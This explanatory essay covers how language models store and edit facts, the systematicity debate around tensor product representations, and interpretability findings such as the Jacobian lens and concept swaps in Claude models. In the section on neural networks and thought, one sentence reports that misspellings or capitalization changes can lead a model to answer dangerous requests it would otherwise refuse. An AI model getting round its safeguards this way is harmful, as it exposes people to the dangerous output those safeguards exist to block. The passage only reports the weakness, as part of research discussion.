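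More data alone doesn't solve the problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains that most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens, so a model may never see them in the other order. Training models on reversed text as well helped. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a small model's training data raised its success from near zero to 50%. So predicting the next token doesn't make the curse unavoidable.

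But a network that can answer in both directions may have stored two separate facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained to fill in hidden words. On facts about invented celebrities, this training raised accuracy on reversed questions to 86% in one type of model and 45% in another. That accuracy dropped to zero if the training never hid the name that came first in the fact. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe could not distinguish that pair from certain pairs of different facts. This suggests that the models stored the fact and its reverse as separate entries, although the probe could have missed a more complicated link between them.

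In this respect a network's facts resemble production rules more than lines of logic.

### Editing a fact

Storing knowledge this way also makes corrections unreliable. Editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT alter selected MLP weights so that the model links a subject to a new attribute. These methods generalize better than training the model on the new sentence, but according to *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), all editing methods suffer from the reversal curse.

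Suppose an edit makes a model complete "The capital of Texas is" with "Houston". If we then ask which state has Houston as its capital, the model may well fail to name Texas. The edit's effect on the Dallas prompt is harder to predict, because the two-step path might now lead to "Houston", while a direct link from Dallas, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, would still favour "Austin".

Earlier work showed that the best place to edit a fact in a model often differs from the place where the fact seems to be stored, so finding the fact first may not improve the edit. Hochman and colleagues suggest this happens because an edit can work at any step the computation has to pass through, even if the fact isn't stored there. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the fact is stored.

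The bilinear approach is meant to make edits consistent by changing how a model represents relations. A single grid for each relation links subject and object, and a lookup can start from either one, much like in the symmetrical toy grid.

### How much fits into the weights

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured capacity using invented biographies whose exact information content they knew. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits. Adding a birth city, university, subject and employer brings each person to about 47 bits, not counting the name. A parameter is a single trained number, such as a weight. At two bits per parameter, each person takes about 23 parameters.

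In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues used random strings instead, so that the models had no patterns to learn and could only memorize. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also used random data, but did not look for the point in training when storage was highest.

| Source | Material and conditions | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
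| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, weights rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 16-bit numbers | 3.5 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, 32-bit numbers | 3.8 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random data, storage not maximized over training | 0.8 |

At two bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Real training is less efficient. When seven eighths of the training text was useless and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When a special token marked the useful text, capacity fell by only a factor of two.

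All these figures are based on the assumption that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Basareh and colleagues dispute this. They trained very small models on up to 49,920 random facts, with as many as 40,000 exposures per fact, and found that the vector length needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But their models also had a table of token vectors, which grew with the number of facts. Random facts can't be compressed, so as their number rises, this table has to hold a growing share of the information. The result is a reason to doubt any fixed capacity figure for a network's layers, but it doesn't show that a whole model can store more facts with almost no added parameters.

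Capacity also affects how a model generalizes. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorize particular passages until they reach capacity, then replace some of that detail with reusable patterns.

The limits of storage show up gradually in a model's answers. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references. Recall quality rose along an S-shaped curve with model size and with how often the topic appeared in training. At the low end, models filled a familiar template with invented details. In the middle, recall improved steadily, and at the top it levelled off. The paper bases this curve on superposition, treating each fact as a signal that must stand out against interference from everything else in the weights. Model size and topic frequency together accounted for about 60% of the variation among the 16 models used to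 fit the curve.

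## Can vectors carry the structure that symbols carry?

To know that cats chase dogs, a system has to represent cats, dogs and chasing, and also which animal does the chasing. The formula `chase(cats, dogs)` shows this by the order of its terms, but a vector has no separate terms to put in order. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks can represent such structure, and whether a network that does is still an alternative to symbols.

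### The language of thought

In 1975 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in a language of thought, or mentalese, which resembles the formal languages of logic and computing rather than English or any other spoken language. In his view, people need mentalese to learn English.

In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) says that language-like representations need parts that can serve as subjects and predicates. These parts must combine into simple sentences, and simple sentences into complex ones. He distinguishes several versions of the claim that there is a language of thought. The weakest is that some mental states represent things in a language-like way. A stronger version adds that the mind processes these states by computation. Fodor's version, which Piccinini calls Classical, adds that the representations and the computation are digital, as in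 an ordinary computer. A Nonclassical language of thought has the same kind of parts and also involves computation, but it isn't digital.

### The argument from systematicity

In 1988 Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this idea to argue against neural networks. They observed that anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". This property is called systematicity. Nobody has what they called a punctate mind, which would understand one of these sentences but not the other.

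Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain why symbols account for this easily. A symbolic system represents the first sentence as `I(a, b, c)`, where `I` stands for introducing and `a`, `b` and `c` stand for the three people. A system that has these symbols and the rule for combining them can also build `I(b, c, a)`. An inference rule that replaces the first term with "someone" gives "Someone introduced Bill to Claire", and it works whoever the first person is.

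A neural network might represent the whole sentence as one pattern, with no part that stands for Ann. It could also learn a pattern for the other sentence, but nothing about neural networks requires it to. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin later described the basic theory of networks as "absolutely indifferent" between systematic and unsystematic designs (quoted in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

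But suppose a network does represent Ann, Bill and introducing separately, and combines them according to their positions. Fodor and Pylyshyn would call it a symbol system built out of neurons. It might explain how the brain implements thought, but the theory of thinking would still be a theory of symbols. On their view, a network can explain systematicity only by implementing the symbolic theory.

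Correct behaviour alone doesn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences, `aRa`, `aRb`, `bRa` and `bRb`. A mind could store them as a list and use all of them correctly. But if every speaker knew all four, the list wouldn't explain why nobody knows only three. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise treats Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim as one about representations, not the behaviour they produce.

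The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could add a rule that allows `a` only in the first position, and the system would then have `I(a, b, c)` but not `I(b, c, a)`. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that such systems are possible but point out that they need an extra rule, whereas a simple symbol system is systematic by default. Other critics have replied that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. The claim that survives these objections is that networks may be systematic, but if they are, something beyond the bare idea of a network has to explain why. Paul Smolensky, one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's main opponents, accepted this and set out to supply the explanation.

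### Why adding word vectors is not enough

Let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" (3, 1) and "chase" (2, 0). If we represent a sentence by adding its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" becomes (1 + 2 + 3, 2 + 0 + 1), or (6, 3). "Dogs chase cats" has the same three vectors in another order, so it also becomes (6, 3), and the sum doesn't show who chases whom. Longer vectors have the same problem.

We could give "cats as subject" and "cats as object" unrelated vectors. The two sentences would then have different sums, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words with 20 possible positions would need a million vectors. What the network learned about cats as subjects also wouldn't carry over to cats as objects. The network could have one of these vectors and lack the other, like Fodor and Pylyshyn's punctate mind.

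### Binding words to roles

A better method has to record which item fills each role. Cognitive scientists call this binding. Smolensky's solution, published in full in 1990, is the tensor product representation. It assigns a vector to each item, or filler, and to each role, then multiplies each filler's vector by the vector for its role.

Let the subject role be (0.6, 0.8) and the object role (0.8, −0.6). These vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. To bind cats to the subject role, we multiply every entry of the cats vector by every entry of the role vector and arrange the products in a grid, called the outer product. We do the same for dogs and the object role, then add the two grids. We leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences.

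```
cats as subject     dogs as object      sum
0.6   0.8           2.4  −1.8           3  −1
1.2   1.6           0.8  −0.6           2   1
```

For "dogs chase cats", the fillers change places and the sum is different:

```
2.6   1.8
2.2  −0.4
```

We find the subject of the first sentence by multiplying its grid by the subject vector. The top row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, and the bottom row gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The result is (1, 2), the vector for cats. Multiplying the grid by the object vector gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs.

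This works because each filler comes back multiplied by the overlap between its own role and the role we ask about. The subject role has an overlap of 1 with itself and 0 with the object role, so when we ask for the subject, the vector for cats comes back unchanged and the vector for dogs is multiplied by 0. We could have built the toy grid in the first section the same way, with the cities as roles and the states as fillers, which is why it could hold the locations of both cities.

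If the subject and object roles overlap by 0.2, asking for the subject would return cats plus a fifth of dogs, or (1.6, 2.2). We can still recover each filler exactly by multiplying with suitably adjusted vectors, as long as no role vector is a combination of the others.

A network's activations are vectors, not grids, but we can write the entries of a grid in a row and let another layer of weights mix them. The general formula is

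```
W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b
```

where ⊗ stands for the outer product, *f* and *r* for fillers and roles, *W* for the mixing and *b* for a fixed shift. After mixing, no single number needs to mean "subject". But we can still change the subject of a sentence by subtracting one filler–role pair and adding another, without touching the rest. Any filler can go with any role, so a network that represents sentences in this way can represent "dogs chase cats" if it can represent "cats chase dogs".

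### Looking for this structure in trained networks

Smolensky offered the scheme as a way to design networks. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, asked whether ordinary networks learn something equivalent through training. With their method, DISCOVER, they try to replace the vectors a network computes with vectors from the formula above.

They first applied it to small networks that reverse a list of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of each network compresses the letters into a single vector, and the other half writes the reversed list from that vector alone. All ten copies reached 100% accuracy on new lists, so the vector must have recorded both the letters and their order.

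The researchers then fitted the formula to these vectors by adjusting its filler vectors, role vectors and mixing weights until its output came as close as possible. Finally, they fed the formula's output to the half of the network that writes the list. If the list was still correct, the formula had captured the information needed to write it.

The formula can't be fitted until someone decides what the roles are. The researchers tried several role schemes, shown here for the list Q M Z C:

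| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right to left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional (letters before, letters after) | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Neighbouring letters | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

With bidirectional roles, the reversing networks kept at least 99.98% accuracy in every copy. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, which makes sense for a task that starts from the end of the list. Left-to-right roles did poorly, so the formula doesn't fit just any set of vectors. The bidirectional scheme, with only 21 roles, also fitted better than the scheme based on neighbouring letters, which has 729, so the number of adjustable values alone doesn't explain success.

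The bidirectional scheme also worked for copying a list and for interleaving letters from its two ends, with an average accuracy of at least 97.3% across four network designs. When the researchers trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, which doesn't depend on their original order, the bag-of-words scheme did much better than before. This is a useful check, because we would learn little about any particular network from a method that found order in all of them.

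### Seven language models

McCoy and colleagues next examined Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Pythia-12b and Qwen3-14b. They needed a single vector that might represent a whole sentence, so they chose the one at the full stop, the first position from which attention can reach back to every word.

To check that this vector contained the sentence, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from it. The network was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It usually got more than 85% of word lists and more than 50% of complex sentences right word for word. When the researchers gave it vectors from the formula instead, roles for subject, verb and object kept accuracy at 100% for simple sentences. For lists, bidirectional roles came close to the accuracy of the models' own vectors.

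On complex sentences, bidirectional roles worked better than roles based on grammar, even when the researchers trained the reader network to write out a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. So the vector at the full stop seems to record word order more than grammar. Because the reader was a new network, these results show what the vectors contain, but not whether the language models use that information.

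### Six tasks in GPT-OSS-20b

For that reason, the researchers also replaced the vectors inside a working language model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b. They gave it six tasks: doing short sums, drawing conclusions from syllogisms, predicting the output of small Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive voice, in the present tense or as questions. They kept the model's own vectors for the fixed wording of each prompt, but replaced those for the rest of the input, at every token and layer, with vectors from the formula.

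The best roles described positions in the particular task, such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter in the list called x". They were also based on the assumption that each token's vector holds information about all earlier tokens. For example, in "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" would contain "spy", bound to a role that combines "subject noun" with the position of "poet". With these roles, GPT-OSS-20b did almost as well using the formula's vectors as using its own. The largest gap in accuracy was 2.36%, in arithmetic. With its own vectors, the model's accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on the passive and above 96% on the other tasks.

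This is strong evidence that the formula preserves what the model needs to answer correctly. It is weaker evidence that the model works the same way on both sets of vectors, because the researchers scored the answers only as right or wrong, without comparing the mistakes.

### Changing who did what

If the model relies on separate fillers and roles, changing one should change its answer predictably. McCoy and colleagues tested 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS-20b. On average, the model gave the answer that fitted the edited input 90.3% of the time.

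Some edits replaced one filler with another. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model should answer −14. The researchers subtracted the 3 from the model's vectors and added an 8 in the same role. The model should then answer −34, as if the prompt had been −2 + 8 × −4. These edits worked 97.8% of the time.

Other edits kept the same words but changed their roles. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers moved "polite" from the object to the subject. The model, which had to put the sentence in the present tense, then described the economists as polite. Moving an adjective worked in 98.0% of cases, moving a clause such as "who advised the poet" in 95.8%, and moving a phrase such as "near the gardener" in 89.2%. Edits based on word order instead of sentence structure had low success rates.

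These edits are more precise than the Texas-to-California swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku because the researchers calculated the change from the formula, even for combinations they had not looked up in another prompt.

The edits also showed where the structure is. Editing the vectors at a word's own position was nearly enough to change a filler. Changing a role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the vectors of later words. Someone who examined only the vectors at "polite" could probably find the word but might miss part of the information about whom it describes.

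### Combinations missing from the fit

All this could still be true if the model had a separate, unrelated vector for every pairing of a word with a role, and the fitted formula had memorized each one. To test for this, the researchers left certain pairs out of the data they used to fit the formula. For example, the data might include "scientist" in other positions but never as a subject, and the formula would then have to predict the vectors for sentences where a scientist is the subject.

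If the pairs were unrelated, the formula would have no basis for this prediction, and the best one could do would be to place all the familiar words and guess where the rest belong. Three remaining words can be arranged in six ways, so the guess would be right one time in six, and with four words one time in 24. The formula did substantially better than such guessing on five of the six GPT-OSS-20b tasks when the input contained larger numbers of unseen pairs.

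Arithmetic was the exception. The sums used only the whole numbers from −9 to 9 in three places, so the model would have needed few vectors to store a separate one for every pair of number and place. Perhaps it does store them that way, but noise in the vectors could also explain the result. Because separate storage remains possible, the successful edits in arithmetic don't by themselves show systematic binding.

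### Limits of the method

DISCOVER tests structures that a person has already thought of. The researchers knew the grammar of their sentences and the layout of their programs, so they could supply sensible roles. Nobody has a list of roles for an ordinary conversation. An earlier version of the method could propose roles itself, but the researchers chose not to use this feature in the 2026 study. All the study's tasks followed templates, and the six-task experiment used only one model.

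The fitted structure may also be richer than the network's own. If a network recorded only the position from the left, bidirectional roles would fit it perfectly, because they include that position. The formula also covers every major scheme for binding items to roles in vectors, so a good fit doesn't show which one the network uses. To find the simplest structure that works, the researchers would have to remove parts of the formula until its accuracy fell, which they did not do.

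The study doesn't explain how a network builds these vectors either. GPT-OSS-20b has no operation that computes outer products of fillers and roles. Its attention and MLP layers produce vectors that the formula describes well, but the steps in between are still unknown. The method helps people with two of the three kinds of inspection, reading and editing a representation, but not with tracing its computation.

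### Structured vectors and unsystematic behaviour

Even a network with structured vectors may fail on new combinations. In a 2020 study, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to turn sentences into representations of their meaning. If "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in the training data, a network often made errors when the word appeared as an object.

McCoy and colleagues suggest an explanation based on older word vectors. In one well-known set, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to the vector for "queen". But that system is a table with one entry per word. If the training text had never contained "queen", the table would have had no sensible vector for it, however regular the other vectors were. Similarly, a network may develop structured vectors only for combinations in its training data. DISCOVER's test can't rule this out, because the researchers withheld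 combinations from the formula but not from the network's training.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to teach a network the missing ability directly. They trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on made-up languages in which some words stand for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a colour three times. Each training example used a new language. The network received a few phrases with their meanings and had to produce the meaning of a new phrase. One word in that phrase had appeared only by itself, so the network had to work out how it combined with the others.

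Twenty-five people did the same kind of task, studying 14 phrases and answering 10 questions. Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time. The network was right 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled from its possible answers. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best version made no mistakes. The network also made some of the same errors as people, but this is less impressive because the researchers had included such errors in its training at about the human rate.

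Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas retested a version of the network that was trained only on correct answers and that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. They kept the original examples and asked 100 new random questions, repeating each one with every assignment of words to colours. The network solved 51 questions under every assignment and 25 under none.

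Some of the network's failures are hard to reconcile with any general rule. In the made-up language, it could handle the equivalent of "blue surround blue after blue thrice", but it often failed when the first blue became red. It answered the changed question correctly 62% of the time when green was the colour it had been shown only by itself, and 16% of the time when that colour was yellow. At Lake's suggestion, Goodale and Mascarenhas also shuffled the examples, which helped, but accuracy with yellow still reached only 41%. The network had been trained on operations that repeat a colour two to eight times, and it couldn't learn from examples to repeat one nine times, or even once.

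Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't give their new questions to people, so we don't know how far human accuracy would fall, but it seems unlikely to depend so heavily on the colour yellow. Their results show that training on many small languages can produce systematic answers within a narrow range without producing a general ability to apply rules.

### What networks can explain about thought

Large language models are trained on far more varied material. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that these models now combine ideas about as well as people do, judged by the same standards. For instance, a model can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, though its training text probably contained few such poems. The article also lists remaining weaknesses. A misspelling or a change in capital letters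 can cause a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. But people reason imperfectly too, and their beliefs about the world often distort their judgement of whether an argument is valid.

Griffiths and colleagues conclude from this that systematic behaviour is no longer good evidence that people think in symbols. They propose using symbolic systems to describe the problems that a mind has to solve, such as working out what a sentence means, and neural networks to describe how it solves them. The models learned from language and computer code, which already have symbolic structure, so symbols would remain important even if nobody had built them into the network.

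This offers an explanation of systematicity, though not the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted. The same words appear in many roles in text, and a network that reuses one vector for each word can handle them more efficiently than one that stores every combination. Training would then favour systematic representations, even though the network's design would not guarantee them. This explanation is enough if unsystematic minds are merely rare, but a tendency that comes from training is too weak to explain why they would be impossible.

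Piccinini questions the other half of the dilemma, the claim that a structured network would merely implement a classical language of thought. He argues that the hardware matters because it limits which representations a system can process and how. He concludes from the evidence about nervous systems that the brain doesn't run a classical language of thought. Some of its representations mirror the structure of language, but the way it processes them is nondigital and also depends on much besides that structure.

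His argument is about brains, so it doesn't transfer directly to GPT-OSS-20b, which runs on digital chips. But his Nonclassical option shows that Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma omits a possibility. A network could have parts that play the roles of subject and object and still process them in ways that no classical symbol system would.

### Implementing symbols or approximating them

McCoy and colleagues take a similar middle position, which Smolensky named limitivism in 1988. On this view, networks would approach symbol systems under ideal conditions, such as unlimited training or no noise, but real networks only approximate them. Edits succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, which fits this view. They would rarely work so well if the roles and fillers did not affect the model's behaviour, and they should always work in an exact symbol system with correctly identified symbols.

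The reader network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from GPT-OSS-20b's middle-layer vectors at their full stops. It did better with the formula's approximations of those vectors, reconstructing 96%, even though it had never trained on them. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's vectors contain a blurred version of the structure and the formula's approximations a sharp one. This is plausible, but the formula starts from the complete sentence and its roles, so it may restore words that the model's vector had lost. That would raise accuracy without showing that the model's vector contained the structure in blurred form.

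A network could implement symbols even if its vectors are only approximate. The voltages in a computer chip vary slightly too, but its circuits keep pushing them back to one of two levels, so a program can copy the symbol `texas` a million times without changing it. A network could correct its vectors in a similar way. In the toy example, overlapping roles turned the vector for cats from (1, 2) into (1.6, 2.2), which is still much closer to cats than to dogs, so a later layer could move it back. If networks do this, errors should stay small over long chains of reasoning. Otherwise, they should build up, as they can in Cyc's long chains of default assumptions.

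The failed edits could also provide evidence. A symbol system applies a rule about subjects in the same way to every subject. If the failures were scattered at random over words and roles, noise would be enough to explain them. But if they clustered around particular words or meanings, that would mean content affects how the network handles structure. This might be useful, because ordinary language is full of idioms and half-regular patterns that strict rules handle badly.

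Researchers could test this more directly by withholding combinations from the network itself. They could train a language model on text in which certain words never occur as objects, then check whether it understands them as objects and whether the formula predicts their vectors. An exact symbol system would pass by default. People might still disagree about what to call the network, since, as Griffiths and colleagues note, philosophers still have work to do on when one kind of system implements another. For someone who wants to correct what a network represents, the pattern of failures matters more than the name. If one edit in ten fails at random, they can check the result and try again, but if edits always fail for the same words, repeating them won't help.

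## Does a language model think in words?

Language models learn most of what they know from text, but they store it in weights and process it as vectors. It is hard to deny that training on language shapes what a model knows if the model has seen little besides text. People often conflate this with the claim that a model uses words for everything it computes between reading a prompt and writing a token. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as someone who learned geography from French textbooks doesn't have to think about Texas in French.

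### Language and thought in people

Brain damage sometimes takes away a person's language but spares much of their other thinking. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies of people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. Some of these people can barely understand or produce a sentence, but they can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what another person believes. Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported in 2005 that three men with severely impaired grammar could still solve sums with brackets. So the men could follow structure in arithmetic even though they had largely lost the ability to follow it in sentences.

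Brain imaging provides similar evidence. The brain areas that respond when people read or listen to sentences, mostly on the left side, respond little or not at all when the same people do sums or logic puzzles.

But most of the adults in the aphasia studies had spoken a language for decades before their injury. Their abilities show that reasoning can run without language, not that people could acquire all their concepts without it. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues that language supplies many of those concepts. Language offers compact codes for ideas that are otherwise hard to hold on to, such as exact numbers. Generations of speakers have refined these codes, and children get them ready-made when they learn the language. The article argues that a powerful enough machine learner exposed to language also picks up a compressed model of the world.

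These positions are compatible. People could get many of their concepts from language even if they don't think in sentences, and Fodor never meant his language of thought to be English.

### One concept, several languages

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do some of its processing in a form shared across languages, rather than in the words of the prompt's language. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features tracked which language to answer in. The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with synonym features they had found using an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.

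The shared features therefore correspond to concepts, not to the words of one language. English still had some priority, because the shared features connected more directly to English output words and answers in other languages depended more on the features that select the language.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for words in language models' internal processing in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later in the text.

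The method starts with a small nudge. If we slightly change the activation at one layer and position, the final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones change too. A Jacobian is the grid of numbers that records how strongly each entry of the final vector responds to each entry of the earlier one. The J-lens uses an average of many such grids:

```
J_ℓ = average of ( ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t )
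```

Here *h* is an activation, *ℓ* a layer and *t* a position, and *t′* is the same position or a later one. The average runs over all these positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this grid and then by the vocabulary matrix W_U, which the model itself uses after its last layer to score every token:

```
lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) )
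```

The function "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a ranked list of words for that layer and position.

For a toy version, take the activation (3, 1) and this grid for J_ℓ:

```
0   2
1   0
```

Multiplying gives (2, 3). Suppose the vocabulary matrix has the rows (0, 1) for "spider", (1, 0) for "web" and (−1, 0) for "ant". Leaving out the rescaling, the scores are 3, 2 and −2, so "spider" comes first. If we had multiplied (3, 1) by the vocabulary matrix directly, as if it came from the last layer, "web" would have come first. Geva and colleagues read their vectors this second way. It works fairly well in late layers but often returns fragments in earlier ones, because a model can use different directions for the same concept at different depths.

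Averaging over many prompts separates what a direction represents from how the model uses it in a particular prompt. In a question about legs, slightly strengthening the "spider" direction in the middle layers makes "8" more likely. Suppose this raises the score for "8" by 4 in one prompt out of a hundred, and the score for "spider" by 1 in half of all prompts. The averages are 0.04 and 0.5, so the lens associates the direction with "spider". With ten prompts, the method already did better than two older methods at finding known intermediate concepts, so a thousand is more than it needs.

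The lens often lists words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one test, the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on the value of 3² − 2. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

### The J-space

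A model's vocabulary contains more tokens than its vectors have entries, so we could write almost any activation as a mixture of word directions if we used enough of them. Saying that an activation consists of words would then be meaningless. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the J-space to weighted sums of a few word directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such sum, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

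The J-space part is small. It typically involved about 25 word directions at once and accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. It had readable content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the next token.

The term "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models experience anything.

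### Swapping one concept for another

Since at least nine tenths of the variation lies outside the J-space, the words in it could be a by-product of computations that happen elsewhere. To test this, the researchers swapped the amounts of two words in the model's activations. For example, an activation with 0.9 of "spider" and 0.1 of "ant" becomes one with 0.1 of "spider" and 0.9 of "ant", and everything else stays the same.

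Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" before the swap and "6" after it. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, the lens showed the rhyme word "fight" before the model began the line that ended in "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "the morning light", so the planned word had also affected the word before it.

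Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The same swap can also change the answers to different questions. With "China" in place of "France", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer. Over a wider range of concepts, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected.

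Swapping the unspoken step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the step before it has computed the answer. This makes it less likely that the direction for "spider" already contains a little of "8" and that the edit therefore changes the answer directly.

The researchers also found directions for the same concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that mentioned or implied each concept. They split each direction into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. They also swapped the remainder while holding the relevant J-space content at its original values, so that the new concept could not enter the J-space in later layers.

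| Task, and what counts as success | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model has chosen (new item among top five answers) | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Question with an unspoken step (new answer ranked first) | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the variance of the directions in the first task and roughly 10–15% in the second. A small, word-related part of each concept's representation therefore had most of the effect. However, all the concepts in these tests had one-word names, which favours a method based on words.

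Anthropic also published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses from outside researchers. One of them, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. With two junior researchers, he repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. The results for prompts in other languages held up, but those for poetry and arithmetic did not. On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the answer always worked at least as well as swapping the step. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and that Qwen is less capable, and he still finds the main claim convincing. For now, the best evidence that unspoken reasoning steps take this form comes from Anthropic's own models.

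### Does the model think in English?

Gurnee and colleagues also asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The model answered 大 ("big"), but in the middle layers the lens also showed the English words "big" and "bigger", along with "Chinese". Replacing "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). The model seems to have worked out the opposite in a form close to English and then translated it into Chinese.

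Nanda has doubts about whether this shows the model thinking in English. He expects an English word and its Chinese translation to have similar directions, so editing one would also partly edit the other. English tokens may also rank higher in the lens because their vectors are longer. He still thinks the model probably favours English by default, but expects models from Chinese developers to use a mixture of Chinese and English. Both this experiment and the earlier one on Claude 3.5 Haiku are consistent with a model that shares concepts across languages but favours the most common language in its training data.

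### What the model can do without the J-space

Some processing doesn't use the words in the J-space even when they are there. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages and swapped the name of the language while the model read the question. These were its answers about a Spanish passage:

| Task | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
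| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" was about equally visible to the lens in every kind of task, but it affected only some of the answers. The model must therefore also have represented the language in another form, which it used to keep writing in Spanish.

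In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right place, which requires some record of their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". A swap that turned the forties into the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

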